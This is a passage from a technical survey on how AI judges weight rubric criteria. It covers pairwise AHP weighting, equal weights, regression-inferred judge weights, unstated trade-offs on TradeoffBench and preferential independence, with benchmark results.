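Importance categories such as "essential" and "optional" require less precision, but someone still has to turn the words into numbers. Pöyhönen reports an experiment in which people compared criteria using verbal labels. They chose "strongly more important" 22% of the time when it stood for a ratio of 5 and 18% of the time when it stood for 2.33. People chose the words in much the same way whatever numbers they stood for. If judges do the same, the developer who wrote the conversion table sets the ratio between an essential and an optional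 criterion.

A developer can also ask for the weights several times and average the answers. This evens out random variation, but if the judge overrates every criterion related to accuracy, those criteria will still have too much weight in the average.

Another approach is to derive the weights from data. In *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) have a model score texts on user-written criteria, and give more weight to criteria whose scores differ more between texts already known to be good and texts known to be bad. These weights measure how well a criterion separates the two groups, not how much a pass is worth. A safety criterion that almost every text passes would get a low weight even if failing it were disastrous.

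### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is based on comparing criteria two at a time. *Not All Criteria Matter* adapts it to rubrics under the name Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW). A language model, called the weighting model, receives the prompt, the rubric and one pair of criteria, and either picks the more important criterion or rates them equal. It compares every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a criterion counts as more important only if the model picks it both times.

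In standard AHP, the person also says how much more important the winner is, on a scale from 1 to 9. ICW gives every win the same ratio, α. The results go into a matrix in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is α if criterion *i* beat criterion *j*, 1/α if it lost, and 1 if neither won. Suppose that α is 3 and that, in the original merge-function rubric, working code beats everything, tests and explanation tie, and both beat layout. With the criteria in that order, the matrix is

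$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&3&3\\ 1/3&1&1&3\\ 1/3&1&1&3\\ 1/3&1/3&1/3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If these ratios fitted together perfectly, each entry would equal the ratio of two weights, and any column would give the weights after rescaling. They don't fit here. Working code counts three times as much as tests, and tests three times as much as layout, so working code should count nine times as much as layout, but the matrix has a 3. ICW therefore uses the principal eigenvector, the list of positive weights *w* that satisfies

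$$Aw=\lambda_{\max}w$$

where λ<sub>max</sub> is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Put less formally, each criterion's weight is proportional to the sum of the entries in its row, with each entry multiplied by the weight of the criterion it refers to. A win over a heavy criterion therefore counts for more than a win over a light one. The weights in this example are 0.49 for working code, 0.21 each for tests and explanation, and 0.10 for layout. A scores 0.70 and B 0.51.

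The eigenvalue also shows how badly the comparisons clash. For *K* criteria it equals *K* if they fit together perfectly and is larger otherwise. Saaty's consistency index is

$$CI=\frac{\lambda_{\max}-K}{K-1}$$

and the consistency ratio divides this by the average index of random matrices of the same size. In the example, λ<sub>max</sub> is 4.15 and the index 0.05. Random four-by-four matrices average about 0.9, so the ratio is 0.06, below the usual limit of 0.1. The comparisons contain no contradiction, and the ratio is above zero only because every win has the same size. A real contradiction, such as three criteria that each beat the next in a circle, gives a much higher ratio, and in that case the three weights come out equal.

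If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the weighting model is given its earlier answers and reasons and compares all the pairs again. ICW keeps the new matrix only if its ratio is lower. The experiments allowed one such round. A low ratio shows that the answers are consistent with each other, but not that they are right, since a model that always ranked layout above working code could also get a very low ratio.

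ICW's question is close to a swing question, though it uses the word importance. The prompt explains that "failing a more important criterion must cost more credit", and tells the model to look at the specific behaviour a criterion requires. But the model only picks the larger of two swings, without estimating how much larger it is. Every entry lies between 1/α and α, so no weight can be more than α<sup>2</sup> times another. The prompt also tells the model to put anything the user explicitly asked for above general quality, so an explicit but trivial formatting request may outrank a serious flaw.

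*Not All Criteria Matter* tests the weights on six sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. All methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts, which came from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and GPT-4.1 was the weighting model. The table gives the share of pairs in which the better response scored higher, with ties counting half.

| Weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Bench, chat | RewardBench, hard chat | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Mean |
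|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.771 | 0.583 | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.805 | 0.720 | 0.730 |
| Direct numbers | 0.778 | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.731 | 0.802 | 0.723 | 0.732 |
| Categories from *Rubrics as Rewards* | 0.782 | 0.604 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Average of repeated answers | 0.780 | 0.601 | 0.768 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| Pairwise, no consistency check | 0.782 | 0.601 | 0.760 | 0.745 | 0.812 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
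| ICW | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.757 |

Weights given directly as numbers did barely better than equal weights. ICW came first on every benchmark, but its average lead over equal weights was under three percentage points. The next-best method, with a mean of 0.747, used no importance judgments and only reduced the weights of correlated criteria. Comparing pairs one at a time seems to matter. When the model judged all the pairs in a single answer, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 0.758, below that of equal weights.

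ICW's margin may be somewhat inflated, because its ratio α and consistency threshold were chosen separately for each benchmark, while equal weights need no tuning. The choice of ratio wasn't critical, however, since every tested value of 2 or more beat the strongest competitor on the average of four benchmarks. People wrote the rubrics in RubricBench, ResearchQA came with its own, and a small model trained to write rubrics produced the rest, so no judge used a rubric it had written itself.

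Changing the model that gave the verdicts affected accuracy far more than changing the weights. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 0.589 when GPT-4.1-mini gave the verdicts and 0.802 when Gemini-3.5-Flash did. ICW added 0.018 in one case and 0.028 in the other. ICW takes 42 queries for a rubric with seven criteria, before any revision, but the same weights can then be used for every response to the prompt.

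The gains over equal weights were larger in training. Three small Qwen models trained with GRPO, using rubrics written by Gemini-3.5-Flash and verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini. AlpacaEval 2.0 then measured how often the models' answers beat reference answers, with a correction for length.

| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
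| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged these final comparisons, so some of the gain could come from policies learning what GPT-4.1 in particular weights heavily.

The evidence on AHP is mixed when a model writes its own criteria. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had models answer legal questions by inventing criteria, comparing them in pairs and scoring the possible answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3% with ordinary prompting to 78.3% with this procedure, and to 81.7% when several automatically created agents shared the work. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B got worse when they followed the same instructions as single agents. These results don't show how much of the change came from the weights and how much from the criteria. People also found the procedure hard. Han and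 colleagues discarded 12 of 20 sets of annotations by groups of law students because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

### Model-generated weights in healthcare

The benchmarks show whether weights lead a judge to the right response, but many decisions have no right answer to check against. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues instead examined whether model-generated weights behave sensibly, in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026). In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B played three roles at an outpatient clinic: intake, provider and scheduler. On a scale from 1 to 9, each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime.

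The agents' first ratings were reasonable. When the description of the clinic showed longer waits, they rated waiting 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on average, and when it showed more overtime, they rated overtime 1.7 to 3.0 points higher. In all 12 combinations of role and situation, the agent gave more weight to its own role's concern than the others did. After the agents exchanged scores and revised them over three rounds, this difference clearly survived in only 3 of the 12 combinations and clearly reversed in 6. Moving all the scores towards their average by a fixed rule kept all 12 differences, because the rule never changes the order of the agents' scores.

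To choose a schedule, Boresta and colleagues divided minutes of waiting by 120 and minutes of idle time and overtime by 60, then multiplied each result by its weight. They point out that the chosen schedule depends on these divisors as well as on the ratings. In one case, the average weights were 0.405 for waiting, 0.178 for idle time and 0.418 for overtime, and the best schedule had 50 minutes of waiting and 6 of overtime. If waiting is also divided by 60, the best schedule under the same weights has 23 minutes of waiting and 16 of overtime. An importance rating doesn't show which schedule the agents would prefer, because it doesn't measure how many minutes of waiting are worth a minute of overtime.

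A second experiment tested trade-offs more directly. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, chose between pairs of set-ups for an emergency department, one with shorter waits and the other with fewer opening hours for its minor injuries unit. Boresta and colleagues inferred the weights from these choices. The 9B model mostly picked whichever option came first. It made the same choice in both orders for only 19% to 26% of the pairs, depending on its role, and in 6 of 30 checks it picked an option that was worse on both measures. The 27B model passed all 30 checks but still favoured the first option. For two of its three roles, the waits and opening hours clearly helped to predict its choices beyond the effect of order. ICW's rule that a criterion must win in both orders is a sensible precaution against this bias, though it turns every order-dependent answer into a tie.

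Neither experiment tested range neglect. The clinic descriptions changed how long patients were waiting, not how much the possible schedules differed, and a clinic with long waits may have good reason to care more about waiting. *Not All Criteria Matter* didn't vary ranges either. A direct test would keep a criterion's topic the same and change what counts as a fail, for instance from a dose 1% too high to one ten times too high, and see whether the model changes the weight. From these studies, range neglect in AI judges is only suspected, based on how people behave and the fact that developers usually ask judges about importance.

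### The case for equal weights

If weights are this hard to get right, it may be better to weight all the criteria equally. Howard Wainer argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) that equal weights can replace fitted ones in a wide range of prediction problems with almost no loss of accuracy. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even crude weighted sums, including ones with equal weights, often predict outcomes better than experts' overall judgments. It matters most to have the right criteria and to know whether more of each one is better or worse.

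A little algebra shows why. If the verdicts on *k* criteria vary equally and independently across responses, the correlation between a sum with positive weights *w* and a sum with equal weights is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k}{\sqrt{k\sum_k w_k^2}}$$

For the original merge-function weights of 5, 3, 3 and 1, the correlation between the weighted and unweighted sums is 12/√(4 × 44), or 0.90. If every pair of verdicts has a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.98. The two sums then rank a large set of responses almost identically, and a judge whose weights are noisy could easily do worse than one that uses no weights.

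The argument weakens when one criterion dominates. With the user's swing weights of 100, 30, 20 and 5 for the same four criteria, the correlation between weighted and equal-weight scores is only 0.73 if the verdicts are independent. The argument also weakens when responses that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on another. If the correlation between every pair of verdicts is −0.2, even the weights of 5, 3, 3 and 1 produce scores that correlate at only 0.77 with equal-weight scores.

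This fits the small gains from weighting in the benchmarks and in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Many pairs of responses stay in the same order under any positive weights, because one response passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more. Weights can change the order only when each response passes a criterion that the other fails, as with A and B.

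## Weights a judge applies without stating them

A judge that gives one overall verdict still trades criteria off against each other, even though it writes down no weights. In the merge-function example, Response A has working code, Response B has a clear explanation and a tidy layout, and both have tests. If a judge picks A, and if its preferences fit a weighted sum, working code must weigh more than explanation and layout combined. One verdict gives only this inequality, but researchers can estimate the weights from thousands of verdicts.

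### Inferring weights from verdicts

Psychologists developed the method to study people. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described a clinician's judgments of patients as a weighted sum of information such as test scores and symptoms. Regression finds the weights for which this sum best predicts the judgments. For an AI judge, the verdicts on the criteria replace the test scores and symptoms.

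Regression recovers a judge's weights well when the scores came from a weighted sum. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on a chemistry exam whose data recorded which criteria each answer met and its total score, but not how many points each criterion was worth. On three of the four questions, regression gave weights close to 1 or 2 points and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals. It explained only 54% on the fourth, where the graders had given 13 answers full marks without ticking any criteria and had adjusted about a sixth of the totals by hand. A poor fit suggests that something besides a sum of the listed criteria went into the scores.

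If the judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, the usual tool is logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1d_1+w_2d_2+\dots+w_kd_k)}}$$

Each *d* is 1 if A does better on that criterion, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The constant *b* represents any general preference for A. Suppose *b* is 0, following instructions has a weight of 0.52, and correctness has a weight of 0.33. If A follows the instructions better and B is more correct, the exponent is −0.19 and A wins with a probability of 55%.

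### Priorities that differ between judges

Those two weights come from a fit for Gemma-4-31B, one of 19 judges that Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared in *JudgeProfile*. The researchers used about 50,000 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and supplied 87 attributes, including clarity, correctness and level of detail. Each judge compared the responses in each pair on one attribute at a time, in both orders, and separately picked an overall winner. An attribute comparison counted only if the judge gave the same answer in both orders.

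The fitted weights were stable within each judge but differed between judges. When Cao and colleagues split the data in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of weights had a reliability of 0.911 to 0.986, after a standard correction for the smaller samples. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609. Estimation error explains little of this gap, since simulated judges with identical weights had an average correlation of 0.944.

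Judges' weights could also differ because the judges assess the responses' attributes differently. To rule this out, Cao and colleagues refitted the weights using the majority's attribute comparisons for every judge. The correlation between judges fell slightly, to 0.575. In these fits, Gemma-4-31B puts more weight on following instructions than on correctness, while Gemma-3-27B puts more on empathy than on correctness. Replacing one Gemma model with the other would therefore change the trade-offs even if the prompt stayed the same.

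The judges split 8 to 11 over one pair of responses about home workouts. All 19 found the second response more specific, and all 18 that judged insight consistently found the first more insightful. Across the whole collection, two judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had answered consistently. This somewhat overstates their agreement, which falls to 69.5% when inconsistent answers are included. Even among consistent answers, agreement was much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy.

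### What the fit shows about the judge's reasoning

The fitted weights predicted about 82% of each judge's choices. But a formula can predict someone's judgments without resembling how they reach them. Cao and colleagues say the weights describe the judge's behaviour, not its internal computation, and Hoffman took the same view of formulas that predict clinicians' judgments.

One reason for caution is that quite different weights can predict almost equally well. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy on the data used for fitting fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. If rough weights predict nearly as well as the best ones, as Dawes found with crude weighted sums, then good predictions are weak evidence for any particular set of weights.

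Correlated criteria make individual weights even harder to interpret. In an example that Hoffman borrows from a statistics textbook, a person's judgments correlate 0.40 with one piece of information and 0 with another, and the two pieces correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the first a weight of 0.80 and the second −0.57. The second would get this negative weight even if the person had never seen it. The 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* include depth, explanatory depth and level of detail, so a low weight on one of them may only mean that its effect is counted in the weights of similar attributes.

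The regression also assumes that the judge adds up its criteria with the same weights for every prompt. If a judge rejects any response with a dangerous error and otherwise goes by clarity, the regression will still produce weights, but no set of weights can describe how that judge decides. Weights that are stable over the whole collection also may not be stable on one kind of task. Within single datasets, the agreement between halves ranged from 0.19 to 0.78, partly because these samples were smaller. A rubric for a single prompt is narrower still.

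Listing the criteria in the prompt doesn't reliably correct the weights a judge gives them. Cao and colleagues tested four judges on datasets whose reference labels recorded which response people, an AI or a benchmark preferred. They took the six attributes that counted most towards each dataset's labels, then tried listing them as a rubric in the prompt and, separately, fitting new weights to the judge's existing comparisons. Fitting was more accurate for three judges and practically equal for the fourth. The rubric moved three judges' inferred weights closer to those that fit the labels, but it moved Qwen3.5-4B's further away, even though that judge's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.8%.

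### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare models' answers on the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. They gave the judges five criteria to score in the same pass as the overall verdict. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the overall verdicts the five scores could explain, which they call schematic adherence. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, a popular judge, more than 90% of the variation remained unexplained.

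The unexplained part could be random noise, or it could reflect qualities outside the five criteria. The judge may also combine the scores in a way that a sum can't capture, which is why Feuer and colleagues fitted a polynomial as well as a straight line. In any of these cases, a reader of DeepSeek's five scores learns very little about why it preferred one answer.

Scores on most criteria also correlated with one another above 0.93, possibly because of a halo effect. Regression can hardly separate the weights of criteria this closely correlated. If two criteria correlate at 0.93, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(1 − 0.93²), or about 2.7, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. So even when a judge's verdicts closely follow its scores, it may be unclear which criterion decided them. The separate calls in *JudgeProfile* are a better basis for inferring weights than five scores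 written one after another, though they may be less like what a judge does when it reads a response once.

### When every weighting must agree

Regression picks one set of weights out of many that may fit about equally well. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) consider this choice arbitrary and keep all the sets that fit. Their method is an early form of what MCDA researchers now call robust ordinal regression. A person compares a few options they know well, and an additive value function is *compatible* if it reproduces all these comparisons. One option is *necessarily* preferred to another if it scores at least as high under every compatible function, and *possibly* preferred if it does under at least one.

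Greco and colleagues allow any value function in which doing better on a criterion never lowers the score. With pass/fail verdicts, each criterion has only one step, from fail to pass, so each function is a set of weights. If the person has made no comparisons, one option is necessarily preferred to another only if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion. If it is also better on at least one, it dominates the other. Each comparison the person makes can settle the preference between more pairs of options.

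Suppose the user with the merge-function prompt says only that working code is the most important criterion. Weights of 5, 3, 3 and 1 for code, tests, explanation and layout put Response A ahead, but weights of 5, 3, 4 and 3 put Response B ahead. Both sets fit that statement, so it doesn't settle which response is better. The user then adds that they would rather have a bare function that works than a tested, explained and tidy one that doesn't. Working code must therefore outweigh the other three criteria combined. Response A wins under every set of weights that meets this condition, although the user never compared the two responses.

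Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, apply the same test to AI judges, with a strict winner in place of "at least as good". They call the permitted sets of weights *W* and write *x* for the difference between two responses on a criterion. The gap between the two scores then lies somewhere between

$$\min_{w\in W}\sum_k w_kx_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{w\in W}\sum_k w_kx_k$$

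The rubric supports the first response only if the minimum is above zero, and the second only if the maximum is below zero. One example is the question "How can I get to campus?" One answer suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. The other briefly recommends a single option.

| Criterion | Two-option answer | One-option answer | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
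| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Score of the two-option answer | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score of the one-option answer | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Depending on the weights, the gap runs from 0.40 in favour of the two-option answer to 0.40 in favour of the other, with a tie at equal weights. A rubric that lists these criteria without weights allows any of these results, so a judge that names a winner must have added something. Pan and colleagues call this *silent value completion* if the judge doesn't state what it added. The term describes the unsupported verdict and doesn't imply that the model intended anything.

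### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to measure the weights a judge applies without stating them. It contains pairs of responses to simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units. A program checks each response for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and a required word, so the verdict on each criterion is certain. In one pair, both responses correctly say whether 66 or 11 is larger, but one adds useless words and the other omits a required fact. Of the 4,200 pairs, 1,345 contain a conflict, meaning that each response is better on at least one criterion. In another 2,566, one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The remaining 289 pairs are tied on every criterion.

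In the main test, the judges saw a list of five entries instead of the responses themselves. Each entry stated whether an unnamed criterion favoured the first response, the second or neither. The judges were to name a winner only if one response dominated, and otherwise to report that the two were equal or that the result was undetermined. The instructions explicitly ruled out weights, priorities and majority votes. All six judges, open-weight models working without a reasoning step, answered every dominance and equality case correctly, but they did much worse when the criteria conflicted.

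| Judge | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Conflicts in which it named the same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |

The last column separates something like a preference from sensitivity to the order of the responses. GLM-4-9B picked whichever response came first in 766 conflicts, which no set of weights explains. In total, 577 choices stayed the same when the order changed. All of them went to the response that was better on more criteria, even though the instructions forbade deciding by majority.

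A majority vote is a weighted sum with equal weights, so it is also a trade-off. Suppose a response wins on four criteria and loses on the fifth. If each criterion has a weight of 0.2, the response is ahead by 0.60. If the fifth has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, it is behind by 0.20. The criteria in the test had no names, so a judge had little to go on except the count. The result is evidence that these models fall back on counting, but it doesn't show that they weight correctness and brevity equally.

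Pan and colleagues also showed the six judges the actual responses and asked which was better, allowing ties. The judges named a winner in 97% to 100% of the conflicts. No single set of weights could reproduce all of a judge's choices. Depending on the judge, one set could fit the choices only after at least 13% to 32% of them were excluded, partly because the order of the responses affected the choices.

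### What reasoning fixes

The rule-breaking almost disappears when models write out their reasoning before answering. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and Qwen3.8-27B on every possible pattern of five entries, in three formats. With reasoning on, the models named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments and still got all the dominance and equality cases right. With reasoning off, they named unsupported winners in up to 79% of conflicts, depending on the model and format. In one of the two violations with reasoning on, EXAONE acknowledged that four criteria conflicted with one, then picked the option favored by the four.

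OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest judge tested, did equally well when it had full responses to read. Under the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicts. When the prompt instead asked for the five comparisons and an overall assessment, without saying how to resolve conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, though it was free to answer that the result was undetermined and did so in 220. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

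In those 176 cases, GPT-6.1-sol again seems to have chosen by counting criteria. It named a winner in 5% of the conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% of those with two against one, and 96% of those with four against one. When the sides were uneven and it named a winner, it always chose the side with more criteria. The criteria had names this time, so it could have put correctness first. In 119 of the cases, it gave no reason for letting some criteria outweigh others.

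This changes the diagnosis. A capable judge can follow a rule about trade-offs, but it can't follow one that nobody has written.

GPT-6.1-sol explained its choices more often when it judged ordinary text. The text came from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and overall. Without a rule for trade-offs, the model picked a winner in 36 of the 37 presentations in which it reported a conflict, and it gave its reason in 29 of them.

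Following the explicit rule didn't make the judges agree with people, however. Pan and colleagues picked out 23 pairs on which all four raters had found the same conflict between criteria. Under the rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable presentations of these pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Neither model broke the rule, because in those cases each had judged the individual criteria differently from the raters and found no conflict.

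People differ in the same way. Using only the human ratings, Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to 2,707 comparisons and checked the result against one rater's overall preference. The rule contradicted that preference in 0.6% of cases when it used the rater's own criterion ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of the other three raters. Using a single other rater's ratings instead of the average gave about the same result on a slightly smaller set, so averaging doesn't explain the difference. Raters can also agree on the criteria and still disagree on the overall winner, as they did in 7 of the 23 unanimous conflicts.

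### Forced choices

One could object that a judge often has to choose. A developer who wants the best of several answers needs a winner, and training requires a score for every response. Refusing to rank conflicting responses would leave many pairs undecided, and Greco and colleagues describe the ranking that comes from dominance alone as usually very poor. Calling such a pair a tie still involves weighing the criteria, because giving the two travel answers the same score treats two options and a cost as worth exactly as much as one clear choice in few words.

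Pan and colleagues accept that an application may need a winner, but say that whoever adds the missing trade-off should declare it as a restriction on the permitted weights. Equal weights are acceptable if they are declared this way. A declared trade-off can be wrong, but others can dispute it, change it and measure its effect.

Pan and colleagues measure this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare conversations with models on four criteria (task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety) and also pick an overall winner. Dominance alone settles 78.0% of the 30,425 comparisons used for evaluation, and where the person had an overall favourite, it contradicts that choice 0.9% of the time. Pan and colleagues then require each criterion's weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40. A response that wins on three criteria and loses on one now leads by at least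 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20, so the rule can name it the winner. If it wins on two, loses on one and ties on the fourth, its smallest possible lead is zero, so the pair stays undecided.

This adds 756 decisions, or 2.5 percentage points of coverage. The number of extra errors is small, but the rule contradicts the person's overall preference in 3.9% of the new decisions, about four times the earlier rate.

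A declared range can also give one criterion special protection. If safety may have a weight of up to 0.55, a response that loses only on safety could be behind by 0.10, so it no longer wins under the rule. This change removes 238 of the 756 added decisions and avoids 14 errors.

A developer with time to check only a few verdicts could start with the undecided pairs. Equal weights produce a winner in 87.8% of the HUMAINE comparisons. Only 8.3% of these verdicts lack the support of the declared range, but they include 54% of the cases in which equal weights contradict the person.

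Asking people for comparisons worked less well than declaring a range of weights. In MultiPref, up to four comparisons per rater narrowed the weights enough to settle 110 more cases, but the results contradicted the rater's preference in 15% of those that could be checked. For 2 of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted all their answers.

A judge's explanation shows its weights less reliably than a formula with written weights does, because the trade-off it states may not have produced the verdict. In a formula, changing a weight changes the score in a known way. Pan and colleagues checked whether the final answer stated a trade-off, but not whether that trade-off had produced the verdict.

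### Self-written rubrics

In all these studies, people or existing datasets supplied the criteria, but criteria conflict in the same way when a model writes them. If a model writes the two-option and one-option criteria for the travel question without weighting them, they still don't determine the winner, just as when Pan and colleagues wrote them. A developer who then asks the judge for one overall rating leaves the trade-off to the judge, as in implicit aggregation.

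If the model also writes the weights, the rubric determines the winner unless the weighted scores tie. The trade-off is then explicit, which is an advantage over an overall verdict. But the model chose that trade-off, and the user's prompt may be compatible with many others. Equal weights in a self-written rubric also make the result depend on how the model divides up its criteria. If it splits "brief" into a word limit and a ban on introductions, brevity counts twice.

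These studies don't test whether a judge's overall verdicts match the weights it has written down. A developer could have a model write a weighted rubric, collect its overall verdicts separately, use regression to infer weights from those verdicts, and compare them with the written ones. This is difficult because self-written criteria change with every prompt, so each prompt needs its own regression. SIGMA draws 16 responses per prompt, so for a rubric with seven criteria, seven weights and a constant would have to be estimated from 16 verdicts. That is too few for reliable estimates, especially if the verdicts on different criteria are correlated.

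## When the value of one criterion depends on another

A weight is one number that applies to every response, whether a judge wrote it down or a researcher inferred it from verdicts. In the merge-function rubric, an explanation earns 3 points whether or not the code runs. That is right only if the explanation is worth the same in both cases, relative to the other criteria. MCDA has an exact condition for this, and no set of weights can represent preferences that violate it.

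### Preferential independence

A group of criteria is *preferentially independent* of the others if, when two responses have the same verdicts on the others, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those verdicts are. For example, tests and explanation are preferentially independent of working code if someone who prefers tests to an explanation when the code works also prefers tests when it doesn't. A set of criteria is *mutually* preferentially independent if every group within it is preferentially independent of the rest.

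Preferential independence is about what someone wants, not which verdicts tend to occur together. Responses with correct spelling usually have correct grammar too, so the two verdicts are statistically dependent. But if a reader values correct spelling just as much whether or not the grammar is correct, the criteria are still preferentially independent. Criteria can also be statistically independent but preferentially dependent. Suppose half of the correct answers sound confident and half sound hesitant, and the same is true of the wrong answers. Tone and correctness are then statistically independent, but a reader who likes confidence only in correct answers has preferences about tone that depend on correctness, and no analysis of the verdicts alone would reveal that dependence.

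A judge may be able to check two criteria separately even when the value of one depends on the other. For example, it can see that a response includes tests without running the code, even though the tests are worth little if the code fails.

### When preferences fit a sum

Every weighted sum implies mutual preferential independence, because criteria with shared verdicts drop out of the difference between two scores.

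The converse needs more assumptions. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that mutual preferential independence guarantees an additive value function,

$$V(x)=v_1(x_1)+v_2(x_2)+\dots+v_k(x_k)$$

under some technical conditions. The preferences must rank all the options without cycles, at least three criteria must matter, and both the criteria and the preferences must vary continuously. One option then has a higher *V* than another exactly when the person prefers it. William Gorman's work in 1968 greatly reduced the amount of checking. With ten criteria, it is enough to test nine pairs that share one criterion, instead of all 1,022 smaller groups. Keeney and Raiffa built their 1976 account on these results. For only two criteria, they require a further condition on trade-offs.

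The flat example shows why continuity matters. The analyst lowered the rent until the person was indifferent, and found that the shorter commute was worth €300. Preferential independence ensures that this figure doesn't change with the floor area. A pass/fail criterion has no intermediate levels for an analyst to adjust, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that independence alone is then not always enough. They were studying judgments about which of two events is more probable, but the mathematics is the same. Take five pass/fail criteria, *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* and *t*, and rank all 32 combinations of passes by a sum with weights 13, 2, 6, 10 and 22. Passing *r* and *t* (28 points) comes immediately above passing *p*, *q* and *s* (25 points). Now swap these two and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged.

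The new ranking still satisfies mutual preferential independence. The swapped combinations differ on all five criteria, so there are no shared verdicts that could be changed, and the swap has no consequences for any other pair. But no weights can reproduce the ranking, which includes these four preferences:

| Preferred passes | Other passes | Required of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | *q*, *s* | *p* > *q* + *s* |
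| *r*, *s* | *p*, *q* | *r* + *s* > *p* + *q* |
| *q*, *t* | *p*, *s* | *q* + *t* > *p* + *s* |
| *p*, *q*, *s* | *r*, *t* | *p* + *q* + *s* > *r* + *t* |

Adding the first three inequalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides gives *r* + *t* > *p* + *q* + *s*, which contradicts the fourth.

Kraft and colleagues also proved that this can't happen with four or fewer items, so independence would be enough for the merge-function rubric but might not be for a rubric with five or more. The practical risk seems small, since the original weights still get 495 of the 496 comparisons right. Preferences that violate independence are a more likely problem.

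### Two preferences that no weights fit

A user who gets working code may care more about tests than about an explanation, because they plan to maintain the code. If the code doesn't run, the tests are of little use, while an explanation at least conveys the idea. Let the weights of working code, tests and explanation be *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub>. The preference for tests when the code runs requires

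$$w_1+w_2>w_1+w_3,\quad\text{so}\quad w_2>w_3$$

and the preference for an explanation when it doesn't run requires *w*<sub>3</sub> > *w*<sub>2</sub>. The original rubric gives both criteria 3 points, which produces a tie in both situations and is wrong each time. Any other weights are right in one situation and wrong in the other. Each criterion still looks reasonable by itself, because a pass is never worse than a fail.

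A confident tone makes a correct answer more useful but a wrong answer more harmful, because the reader is less likely to check it. The weight for confidence would therefore have to be positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. If the rubric always rewards confidence, a confident wrong answer scores higher than a hesitant wrong one. In GRPO, this matters most on hard prompts, where the responses in a group may all be wrong. The correctness criterion then doesn't separate them, and the update favours the confident ones.

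### Right order, wrong distances

A weighted sum can still rank responses correctly when criteria interact. Suppose working code with tests is worth 10, working code alone 4, tests alone 3, and neither 0. Code and tests together are worth more than the sum of their separate values, but weights of 4 and 3 give scores of 7, 4, 3 and 0, which keep the responses in the right order. Those weights are therefore good enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best response.

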